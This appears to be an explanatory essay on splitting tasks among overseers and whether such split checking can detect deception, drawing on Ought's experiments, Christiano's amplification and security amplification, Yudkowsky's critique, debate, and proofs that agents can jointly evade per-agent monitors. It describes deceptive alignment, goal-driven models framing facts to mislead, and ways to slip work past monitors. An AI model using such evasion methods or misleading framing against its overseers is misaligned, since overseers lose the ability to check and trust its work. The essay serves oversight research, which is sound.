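# Task Splitting and the Detection of Deception

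## Splitting a task and judging its parts

Decomposition, or splitting, means dividing a task into parts that different people or AI systems do or judge separately. AI safety researchers turn to it because AI systems produce more work, and harder work, than one person can check. Many overseers, the people or models that check work, might each be able to check a part. But they may miss deception when the work is split this way. A reader often notices that an account is misleading by comparing one part with another, or with something the account leaves out. An overseer usually sees only one part, and may have nothing to compare it with.

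### Why people split tasks

The simplest reason to split a task is its size. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a job, or take in enough of it to judge how well an AI system did it. The paper's smaller example is the question of what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Someone who cannot hold the document in mind may still be able to break the question into smaller ones, each depending on less of the text, until only questions about isolated facts remain.

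Splitting also saves time. For a proposed transit system, one copy of a model can estimate costs while others assess how well the design serves different groups of residents, and a human then weighs the answers. Small steps are also easier to inspect. A person who could not follow a long argument can often tell whether a single quotation supports a claim. Some designs, known as low-bandwidth oversight, keep every input tiny so that none can corrupt the overseer.

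Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can take much more effort than considering the problem whole. When the goal is to detect deception, the concern is instead that splitting the task can lose information.

People can split the work of a task or the work of judging its result. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried both. In what it called factored generation, participants divide a task, hand out the pieces and assemble the result. In factored evaluation, they divide the job of judging an existing result. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) uses the example of finding the nouns in a sentence. A participant in factored generation has to list them all, while a participant in factored evaluation has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question of what the nouns are. Ought switched to evaluation in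 March 2019, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and partly because generation needed enormous trees of sub-tasks. The trees then grew large under evaluation too. One ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without reaching an answer.

AI agents now routinely split work. An orchestrator, the agent that holds the overall task, passes parts of it to subagents, which usually have separate contexts. A subagent may therefore not know what its part is for. This differs from dividing only the checking among overseers, where whoever did the work still knows its overall purpose.

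Divided checking also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. In an experiment on arguments about film reviews, Ought (2020) used the weakest-link rule, which accepts the whole only if every part is acceptable. This rule is strict about faults within the parts but doesn't catch a fault that lies in none of them.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of solving and judging problems with workers who see very little owes most to Paul Christiano, who wanted to train AI systems on questions that their trainers cannot answer. In his scheme, iterated amplification, a human *H* receives a question *Q* and has several copies of the current model *X* to help. *H* writes a subquestion, *X* answers it, and after a fixed number of rounds *H* combines the subanswers into an answer to *Q*. Christiano and colleagues call this joint system Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) and train *X* to predict its answers.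 The improved *X* improves the joint system in turn, and the cycle repeats. At first *X* answers at random and *H* does all the work, but as *X* improves, *H*'s role becomes mostly coordination.

The experiments in the 2018 paper used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in the human's role. The model learned them almost as quickly as when it was trained directly on correct answers, so the training loop can work. The experiments did not test whether people can decompose messy real questions, as the paper acknowledges.

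Ought took up that problem in its 2018 factored cognition project, which *Factored Cognition* introduces with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level, and so on. The question is what this tree of people could and could not work out.

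The project is relevant to deception because it requires people to work on each piece of a task in isolation. At the end of that year Ought (2018) was still describing the pieces as "small, mostly context-free", so that people who do not know the big picture could supervise them. Isolation was also the least tested part of the project. As of that summer, Ought (2018) had run only informal trials in which one person broke down the whole task, and it wanted about five participants to find out how much harder the work became when nobody could remember the other pieces. By 2019 its judges could read at most 650 characters, while two experts, one honest and one trying to trick them, read a whole music review.

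### Context, and a report with no false statement in it

Context is information outside a part that changes how the part should be judged. Ought expressed the idea in probabilities. Let *S* be a claim about a text *t*, and let *q* be a short quotation from it. The trouble arises when

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A claim can be more likely true than not given a quotation alone, but almost certainly false given the whole text. In one of Ought's cases, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the hints were scattered through the review, and no short extract contained enough of them to correct the impression. A judge who saw only those quotations could therefore believe the claim without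 being careless.

In this invented example, no statement is ambiguous. A report on a new drug states that 200 patients took it, 150 of them improved, and none died. Three overseers each check one statement against the hospital's records and find it true, so the report passes under the weakest-link rule. Because three in four patients improved, readers conclude that the drug works. But the report does not mention another 200 patients who took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Of these, 150 also improved. The difference between the groups is 75% − 75% = 0, so the trial offers no sign that the drug made anyone more likely to improve.

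Checking the three statements more carefully would not help, because they are true. Somebody has to ask what happened to the patients who did not take the drug. An overseer with experience of clinical trials might well ask that on seeing only "150 improved", so background knowledge can replace some of the missing context, though it cannot supply the placebo figures. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of misinformation in the news, calls this kind of gap "comparative omission", the exclusion of comparative data, and lists it among eight types of omission.

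### Misleading is not the same as deceptive

Suppose an overseer does ask, and finds the placebo group. The report is then plainly misleading, but that does not show that anyone meant it to be. Three terms help separate these issues. An error is a mistake of fact, such as writing 150 where the records show 105. Misleading content leads a reader to a false belief, even if every statement in it is true and no one intended the result. Deception is misleading someone on purpose.

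Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness in much this way, as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. One example is a social media post with accurate figures for poverty in the United States under two presidents. The post encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, and gives little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, which also affected the numbers. An overseer can establish all of this without knowing anything about the person who wrote the post.

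Intent is much harder to establish, because a model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

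To tell such cases apart, researchers need evidence about what the system believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such evidence is at best hard to get. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is relying on a view of what the opponent thinks, and would play differently if that view changed. Researchers can test the dog by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical, and they can test a model by changing its prompt and seeing how its output changes. They can't do this with a single finished text. An experiment in which overseers catch misleading texts therefore doesn't show whether they could recognise an intent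 to deceive.

Papers define deception and lying differently, so their results need to be read with those definitions in mind. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically produces false beliefs as deception, whether or not it is intended. The most common definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so nobody can lie by omission, and the drug report contains no lie. Some philosophers also hold that a person can lie without trying to deceive. The entry gives Thomas Carson's example of a student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth, because the dean punishes only those who confess. A perfect lie detector would therefore flag the student, who isn't trying to deceive anyone, but not the drug report.

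### Five ways a whole can mislead

A whole can mislead although each of its parts passes inspection. Five ways of doing it cover most of the cases that matter for divided oversight:

- Omission: the drug report leaves out the placebo group.
- Order: "The firm hired a new director and profits doubled", when the profits had doubled first.
- Quotation out of context: a poster quotes "a triumph" from a review that called the film "a triumph of marketing over talent".
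- A word whose meaning shifts: a clinic truthfully reports that most patients "recovered", meaning that they went home, and adds that people who have "recovered", meaning cured, need no more treatment.
- Many weak signs that no one adds up: forty payments each fall just below the limit that requires a second signature, and all forty go to the same supplier.

A judge who reads one sentence at a time may miss a true conclusion as easily as a false one. Ought cites a paragraph from a film review that is favourable as a whole, although no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality.

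Fact-checkers often examine messages that arrange true statements in misleading ways. Yi collected 2,216 fact-checked messages and could assign a main mechanism to 2,052. Omission or selective presentation accounted for 17.6% of those, authentic material in the wrong context for 11.2%, and fabrication or alteration for about 16%. Fact-checkers pick messages because they look doubtful, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary writing.

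AI systems can produce the same effect without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models six facts bearing on a decision, three favourable and three adverse. Each model summarised them twice, once under a prompt asking for neutral support and once under a prompt giving it an institutional role and a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. Over 160 scenarios, the models kept about 99% of the facts under both prompts. But the goal raised by roughly 11 percentage points, averaged over the models, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first. It also shifted the wording towards the goal in all 12 models. An overseer who checked only whether each fact was included would have noticed almost no difference between the summaries.

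A prompt with six one-line facts puts little pressure on a model to drop any, so this result doesn't show that models rarely omit things. A summary of a hundred-page document has to leave nearly everything out. Tests of omission are also scarce. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis.

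### Measuring detection

Suppose that 20 texts in a batch of 100 are misleading. A detector flags 25 texts, and 15 of those are misleading. Its recall, the share of misleading texts it caught, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The ten wrong flags are false positives, and the five misleading texts it missed are false negatives. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 85%, only slightly better than the 80% that a detector would score by never flagging anything.

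Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading omissions in news previews, found that models built for step-by-step reasoning caught more of the misleading previews than standard models did, but their precision was much lower because they also treated minor, harmless inconsistencies as warning signs.

The word "positive" means different things in different studies. For Ought, a positive is a claim that judges accept as true, so a false positive is a false claim that they accepted. For a detector of misleading texts, the same error is a false negative. Ought cared most about high precision, which in its usage means that few accepted claims are false.

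Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen. AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random good case above a random bad one. If two honest texts get trust scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two misleading texts get 0.7 and 0.2, the honest text scores higher in three of the four possible honest-misleading pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

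A detector with a high AUC-ROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because the measure doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them sabotage, and a monitor catches nine of the ten while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The monitor's AUC-ROC would be roughly 90% or better, but its operators would get about 100 false alarms along with the nine real ones, a precision of around 8%.

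## The view that splitting hides deception

A detector can respond only to what it sees. The main argument against splitting is that some deceptions change nothing that any single overseer sees. It has three premises:

1. Deception can lie wholly in the relations between parts, such as their order.
2. Each overseer sees only one part.
3. The final verdict depends only on the overseers' verdicts on their parts.

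If all three hold, some deceptive work will pass unless the overseers also reject honest work, and more skilful overseers will do no better.

### A director who sold her shares

Suppose a company loses its main contract on 10 March and doesn't disclose it. On 17 March, a director who knows about the loss sells most of her shares. A later report to investors could read, "The company lost its main contract. A director sold most of her shares." If the report reversed those two sentences, readers would probably think the director sold before the loss, so they would have less reason to ask whether she used inside information.

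One overseer checks the sentence about the shares against trading records, and another checks the sentence about the contract against the company's letters. Both sentences are true, and neither contains a date. Each overseer sees the same sentence and the same records whichever version the company publishes, and so gives the same verdict.

The general proof is just as short. Take an honest text *h* and a deceptive text *d*, and cut each into *n* parts. Overseer *i* sees part *p*<sub>i</sub> and gives the verdict *J*<sub>i</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub>), and a rule *F* turns the *n* verdicts into one. If *p*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>(*d*) for every *i*, then

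*F*(*J*<sub>1</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*h*)), …, *J*<sub>n</sub>(*p*<sub>n</sub>(*h*))) = *F*(*J*<sub>1</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*d*)), …, *J*<sub>n</sub>(*p*<sub>n</sub>(*d*))).

Whether *F* is the weakest-link rule, a majority vote or a weighted average of scores, it has to accept both texts or reject both. If the overseers are inconsistent, the two texts still have the same chance of passing. On a test set containing only such pairs, the AUC-ROC would be 50%.

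The proof also covers omissions, as long as a "part" includes everything its overseer consults. If only 80 of the placebo patients missing from the drug report had improved instead of 150, readers would have been right to conclude that the drug works. Overseers who can open only the records of patients who took the drug would see the same thing in both cases.

Under the weakest-link rule, the overseers can fail even if each knows the date of its own event. Suppose the report mentions the sale first and both overseers know this. The sale took place on either 3 or 17 March, and the loss on either 10 or 24 March. The report is misleading only if the sale was on the 17th and the loss on the 10th. To let the three honest combinations through, the shares overseer has to accept both sale dates and the contract overseer has to accept both loss dates, so the misleading combination passes too. The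 overseers therefore fail whenever each part of a deceptive text also occurs in some honest text that ought to pass, even if no single honest text has exactly the same parts.

This problem also arises in networks. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) describes a network whose nodes must decide together whether they form a path (a line with two ends) or a cycle. Each node sees only its immediate neighbours, and the network passes only if every node accepts. Every node in a cycle has two neighbours, as does a node in the middle of a long path, so nodes that accept all paths also accept cycles. The reverse task, accepting cycles and rejecting paths, is easy because the node at the end of a path has only one neighbour and can reject.

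### Putting the lie where one overseer can see it

Readers infer order from undated sentences. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people should recount events in the order they happened, and *The Pragmatics of Sentential Coord. with And* points out that this applies to separate sentences as much as to clauses joined by "and". In three experiments, *When Order Matters and When It Doesn’t* recorded people's brain activity as they read about events they had just watched in a game, such as someone turning over two cards. Sentences that reversed the order produced a stronger response of a kind the study links to extra processing effort, even when the order did not affect the players' winnings.

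Courts also recognise that true statements can mislead together. *McMahan & Company v. Wherehouse Entertainment, Inc* (Pratt, 1990) concerned debentures, a type of bond, which holders could make the company buy back after certain takeovers unless a majority of its "Independent Directors" approved the deal. The directors approved a takeover that left the debentures worth about half their face value. The lower court dismissed the case because the company's statements to investors were "literally true". The appeals court sent it back, holding that a jury could find that the statements, taken together and in context, would have misled a reasonable investor. Judge Pratt criticised the lower court's reading of the statements as "atomistic". One of the three judges dissented, partly because the company had fully disclosed the directors' power to approve a deal.

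The case supports the first premise less than it might seem to. All but one of the directors counted as independent, and the law required them to protect shareholders, whose interests could conflict with those of the debenture holders. An overseer who knew company law might have spotted the problem from the clause about "Independent Directors" alone. Many half-truths can likewise be spotted from one part by someone with the right background knowledge. In an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, reported in SCOTUSblog's account of a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents that he had dessert. A parent who has seen the empty plate can spot the deception from that statement alone. Deceptions that depend *wholly* on the relations between parts are a much smaller class than misleading texts in general.

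Overseers can shrink that class further by requiring more detail in each part. If every event in the report needs a date, the company has to write that the director sold on 17 March and that it lost the contract on 10 March. Readers can then work out the order, whichever sentence comes first. To keep them believing that the sale came first, the company would have to give a false date, perhaps by moving the sale to 3 March, and the overseer with the trading records could catch that alone.

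The path-and-cycle problem has a similar remedy. Each node on the path gets a label giving its distance from one end, and checks that label against its neighbours'. A node labelled 5 should have one neighbour labelled 4 and, unless it is at the far end, another labelled 6. A node labelled 0 should have only one neighbour. If someone tries to pass off a cycle as a path, at least one node's check will fail, whatever numbers they assign. The node with the smallest number has no neighbour with a smaller one, so its check fails unless its number is 0, and in that case it fails because the node has two neighbours. The labels are also short, with about 20 binary digits being enough for a path of a million nodes. Feuilloley notes that labels can certify every property of a network, though some properties need much longer ones.

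Both remedies depend on someone knowing which relation matters. Requiring a date for every event does not help in the placebo case, nor does requiring every trial to report its comparison group help in the director's case. Even with dates, a company that wants to mislead its investors can look for a relation that no rule covers. It could follow its report of the sale with a true sentence about the director buying a house, so that readers assume this is why she sold.

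### Changing who sees what

The premises that each overseer sees one part and that only the verdicts count describe how the checking is organised, and its designers can change that. They can give one overseer both sentences and both sets of records. They can also ask each overseer to return the date it found along with its verdict, so that whoever combines the answers can put the events in order. Christiano's iterated amplification already allows something like this, because the human who combines the subanswers can ask another subquestion, such as which event came first, though only if they think to ask it.

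The proof shows that if the cut is fixed and the final rule uses only the verdicts, no overseers, however good, can separate an honest whole from a deceptive one that gives them the same parts. It does not show how often such pairs occur in practice, or whether someone who saw the whole would do better. For example, a person who read both sentences of the reversed report but had no records would be misled in the same way as the investors.

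Two recent papers prove versions of the same result for AI agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows that two agents can do a forbidden thing together even if neither can do it alone. For example, an agent that can read private customer records but can't send anything out can't leak them, and neither can an agent that can send emails but can't read the records. Together they can. Spera describes the counterexample as deliberately minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper also examines 900 recorded runs, from two public collections, in which AI systems used several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier results at once. The structure the argument needs is therefore common, but the figure doesn't show how often it leads to harm. Spera works for a company that sells AI software and has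 a provisional patent on the paper's methods for checking such systems.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) addresses oversight more directly by giving each agent its own monitor. One agent runs a program and sends the output to another, which runs a second program on it. Together the two steps compute exactly what a dangerous program would, but neither does so alone, so even monitors that could recognise the dangerous program perfectly let both steps through. Franco and Gershenson distinguish limits on what a monitor can work out from limits on what it can see. Letting one monitor read every agent's context removes only the limits on what it can see, and they add that such access may be impossible in practice when the agents belong to different organisations.

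The construction depends on a strict definition of danger, under which a program is dangerous only if it gives the same result as the forbidden one on every input. In the proof, the first agent only disguises the input, by doubling it and adding an odd number. The second agent's program reverses the disguise and then runs the forbidden computation. A monitor reading the second program would have good reason to suspect it, even though the program doesn't meet the definition. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that an attacker could split any dangerous task into pieces that look innocent to a sensible observer.

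### Yudkowsky's challenge

The best-known version of the view predates these proofs. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged capability amplification, the step in Christiano's scheme that combines weaker agents into a more capable system. "Not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output," Yudkowsky wrote. An aligned system is one that pursues the goals its designers intend. He expected Christiano to agree with this, but wanted to know which further assumption would make the whole aligned.

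To explain the worry, Yudkowsky adapted John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. He imagined moral people operating the elements of a computer in the same way, each with only a small job to do. Even if they were free to refuse a step, they wouldn't know when to, because none of them would understand the overall computation well enough to tell whether it was being used for good or evil.

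This worry is broader than the three-premise argument because it concerns the people doing the work as well as the people checking it. Nobody in the story has to lie for the computation as a whole to produce a plan to mislead its users. If it did, an overseer could inspect every operation and find that each had followed its rule.

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, meaning a search for ways to reach a goal that nobody intended. But he said his case had never depended on aligned parts guaranteeing an aligned whole. He thought specific pressures within a system make it unaligned. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in a way that added ability but not the pressures, and repeat. He also expected to need other safeguards, including a smarter overseer with some insight into how a weaker agent reached its decision.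 He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into smaller parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

So they agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. The open question was whether people could find a way of combining the parts that would guarantee one.

### Pieces that cannot conspire

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes a similar point about the inside of a single AI model. The essay gives the personal view of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano later founded. It discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its designers' goals while pursuing others. The essay calls it "extremely bad" to check a model one neuron at a time on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned. Deceptive alignment, it argues, "lives in how the components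 interact", as all thinking does.

The essay argues that the pieces produced by splitting must be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. It doesn't conclude that splitting is useless. One approach is to look for pieces that are both simple and independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the others. Neurons are not independent in this sense, because their behaviour is correlated.

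An example from number theory shows how assuming independence changes an estimate. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 of the 100 numbers they check do. Ordinary sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of about 60%. The essay's alternative starts from 50% and treats each number as independent of the others, so 100 results out of a billion barely move the estimate. The author prefers this method for judging a model that may behave well only where people look. But the method could give terrible estimates if the independence assumption is false, and the author acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to find and use the hidden structure that would correct them.

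### The reply from large software projects

Supporters of splitting can accept that understandable parts may form a baffling whole. They reply that engineers can choose to build systems that people can inspect, and often do. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and a computer chip factory can have billions of components. No one understands all of either, but the people who work on them can usually find out what a part does and why it is there.

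In software, interfaces make much of this possible. An interface states what one module, or section of a program, may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that two modules remain safe when combined if engineers have verified each one and both keep to safety interfaces at their boundaries. The proof follows control from one module to the other. While a module is running, the guarantee already proved for it applies, and the interface ensures that the other module can rely on what it receives. Engineers can use different methods to verify the two modules.

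Interfaces help with programs in roughly the way that dates help with the report on the director. They turn a fault in the relation between parts into a fault in one part. But someone has to write the relation down first, and even honest engineers miss some. Suppose a building's fire system turns on the sprinklers, and its flood system then detects water on the floor and shuts off the supply. The building burns even though both systems meet their specifications. An interface for "does not mislead" is even harder to write, because what misleads people depends on what they already believe.

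An adversary makes any gap much more harmful. Suppose that the interfaces cover 99 of the 100 ways in which two modules can affect each other. If accidental faults are spread evenly, one in 100 will fall in the gap, but an attacker who knows where the gap is can use it every time. A good record with honest programmers therefore says little about how well the same checks would work against a programmer, or a model, that was trying to get past them. The ARC essay makes the same distinction between nature and AI models. It accepts learning about real-world data from samples because nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so.

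The software analogy carries over best when the overseers choose the interfaces and an adversary has to make a false statement that can be checked in order to satisfy those interfaces. Even then, software teams run the assembled program before releasing it, as well as inspecting its modules. The nearest equivalent for the company's report would be to show it to a few people, ask them when the director sold her shares, and compare their answers with the trading records and the date of the lost contract.

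## The view that splitting protects the overseer

The company's report may mention the director's new house to stop readers from wondering why she sold her shares. An overseer who receives only the trading records and the sentence about the sale will not see that reassuring explanation. The extra context helps the company in this case because the company wrote it.

Whoever does a piece of work usually writes most of its context too. An AI agent that changes a program, for example, also writes the code comments, the summary of the change and the account of how it tested the result. An overseer who reads all of this knows more, but if the agent is trying to get something past the overseer, the extra text also gives it more chances to mislead.

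A perfect reasoner who knew how the agent chose its material could allow for the selection, so on average more reading would never make their verdicts worse. The case for splitting as a protection therefore depends on overseers having weaknesses that a text can exploit. People and AI models both have such weaknesses, but it is much less clear how short a text can be and still exploit them.

### Security amplification

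In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working on a problem together. An attack is any sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding copies protects against random failures but not against attacks. If each copy failed at random on one day in a million, a majority vote of three would fail on about three days in a trillion. But an argument that persuaded one copy would persuade the other two, because all three would read the same words. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

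Christiano's solution is to keep each member's input too simple to contain an attack. Let *k*<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. The group breaks each question into simpler ones until it reaches questions of complexity *k*<sub>0</sub>, which it can't break down further. If *k*<sub>0</sub> is below *k*<sub>A</sub>, the group can split any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces that are each too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Christiano hopes that repeatedly building groups out of groups would eventually put every attack out of reach.

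He measures complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with a question when picking questions at random. If μ(*Q*) is the probability of picking *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the imagined person picks a random question, breaks it up and takes one of the pieces. A piece that belongs to many larger questions is therefore likely to come up, which makes it simple. "When did *a* happen?" might come from asking whether *a* caused the Great Depression, or from asking whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question has *N* pieces, and the *Q*<sub>i</sub> are all the larger questions that lead to the piece *Q*′, then

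μ(*Q*′) > Σ μ(*Q*<sub>i</sub>) / 2*N*.

With 16 pieces per question, a piece is sure to be simpler than the original if someone who saw only the piece would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. To meet this condition, the piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. By this measure, a piece becomes safer by losing context, which is what worries critics of splitting. Christiano was sure this definition was not the right one and expected someone to find a better one.

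### How small the inputs would have to be

The scheme needs evidence that the simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people working full time, each trying a question every 30 seconds, could get through about two million a year. They might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they searched for likely ones instead of trying questions at random. He concluded that a team could test whether 100 million random questions contained an attack, and he would have been surprised if it found one that worked on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly safe relying on 10<sup>8</sup> questions and fairly unsafe with 10<sup>30</sup>, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

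William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight and read the two numbers as sizes for the whole set of inputs an overseer may receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>8</sup> two-word phrases and close to 10<sup>30</sup> seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so Saunders put the range at roughly 10 to 38 words of typical text. For images, the range was 6 to 24 pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey. The figure for English implies that each word adds only about 2.7 bits. At five bits a word, the range would be about 5 to 20 words.

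Saunders reads Christiano's numbers slightly differently from how Christiano meant them. Christiano asked how many randomly chosen questions someone could try before meeting an attack. An adversary doesn't choose at random, so if the overseer may receive any input in a fixed set, every input in that set has to be safe. People could just about check 10<sup>8</sup> inputs directly, since at Christiano's rate it would take 500 people a year. A computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 30 trillion years to check 10<sup>30</sup>.

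These limits are far tighter than researchers have usually tried. Ought's limit of 650 characters, a little over 100 words, is well above the size Christiano thought unsafe. Ought's experiments can show what judges lose when they see only part of a text, but they don't test this kind of protection.

### Replacing the overseer with a lookup table

If an overseer can receive only a fixed, finite set of inputs, someone can put every input to a human in advance and write down the answers. Saunders pointed out that the resulting lookup table could then replace the human. The human must not carry memories from one question to the next, or the same question might get different answers. Arguments can't change the table's answers, and people can inspect every entry. Because a table could replace each overseer, anyone who doubts that an enormous number of lookups could do a certain job should also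 doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

Such overseers can still work on long documents, because they can pass material to each other without reading it. Suppose they must decide whether a 50-page report supports its conclusion. One overseer receives the question "Does [A] support [B]?", in which A and B refer to text it doesn't see. It asks a colleague for the claims in A that bear on B, gets back a reference to those claims, and passes that on with a question about the first one. Only the overseers at the bottom of this chain read any of the text, and each reads just a few words, so none of them reads the report's argument or can be persuaded by it.

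But then none of them can notice that the report is misleading either. That ability has to come from the plan for asking questions and combining answers. If the plan includes no question about a comparison group, no entry in the table will make up for it, and the identical-parts proof applies in full. Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight is no longer a way for AI to learn from humans how to reason. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that.

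The plan can also go wrong without any attack. Christiano gave the example of a group that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues its own approximate picture of the user's values, with nothing to make it defer to the user where the picture is wrong. Christiano thought being sensible would not be enough to avoid such mistakes, and people would need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause them. He called the method of passing around unread pieces meta-execution. He later decided that it couldn't provide security on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

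### What a high-bandwidth overseer risks

Saunders contrasted this with high-bandwidth oversight, in which a human has between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input. The human can read as much of the input as time allows, delegate parts of it and read the results. Ought's thought experiment about a person with 15 minutes and 100 assistants is an example. High-bandwidth overseers use their common sense, so nobody has to write down in advance everything that might make a report misleading. Saunders thought people could already build some version of it in 2018.

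When overseers can write answers of any length, corruption can spread from one to another. One overseer might go wrong by chance or because its input contained an attack. Other overseers then read its answers, which can repeat any argument that corrupted it. The risk grows with the size of the group. If each overseer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 1% in a group of 10,000 and 63% in a group of a million. A corrupted low-bandwidth overseer can still give a false answer, but its answers are too short to pass on a long persuasive argument.

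AI agents can face a similar risk when they inherit everything another agent has read. According to Saunders, Christiano thought that low-bandwidth oversight was the most likely solution, but that researchers might instead be able to secure the final trained model by improving its worst-case behaviour, even if its overseer was insecure.

Saunders also warned against crediting the scheme with the advantages of both versions. High-bandwidth oversight seems workable because it resembles ordinary delegation between people, but Christiano's argument for security applies to the low-bandwidth version. After separating the two, Saunders was more nervous about whether the approach would work.

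### The one-pixel game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game that is the best-known reply to doubts about judging something large from inputs of a few words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One argues for the truth and the other for the lie. They can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image to show where they mean. Each may also reveal one pixel to the judge, and these pixels are the only things the judge can be sure are true.

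Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel.

One pixel each is enough, mainly because the threat of revealing a pixel deters lying. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right, so the judge can accept many claims about pixels without seeing the pixels themselves.

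Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely hard to lie successfully. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the work, adds that inventing a detailed lie is hard work, so the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. Christiano played three rounds of a similar game and, as Saunders quotes him, thought the honest side could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by working up from claims about pixels to claims about ears and then animals.

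The game is better evidence that a judge needs to *verify* very little than that a judge is safe when seeing very little. The judge listens to both debaters at length, and one of them is lying. A persuasive debater could manipulate the judge through the conversation, which is the danger that low-bandwidth oversight is meant to remove. The evidence also comes from a few informal games among people who knew the idea, and a skilled AI system might find lies that they couldn't.

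Irving and colleagues ran a more formal test without any conversation. The judge was an image classifier that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. In the test, two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the programs when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar.

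Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. A 5 has a gap where an 8 has a line, but the honest player couldn't show the judge that gap. The missing placebo group in the drug report is a similar gap.

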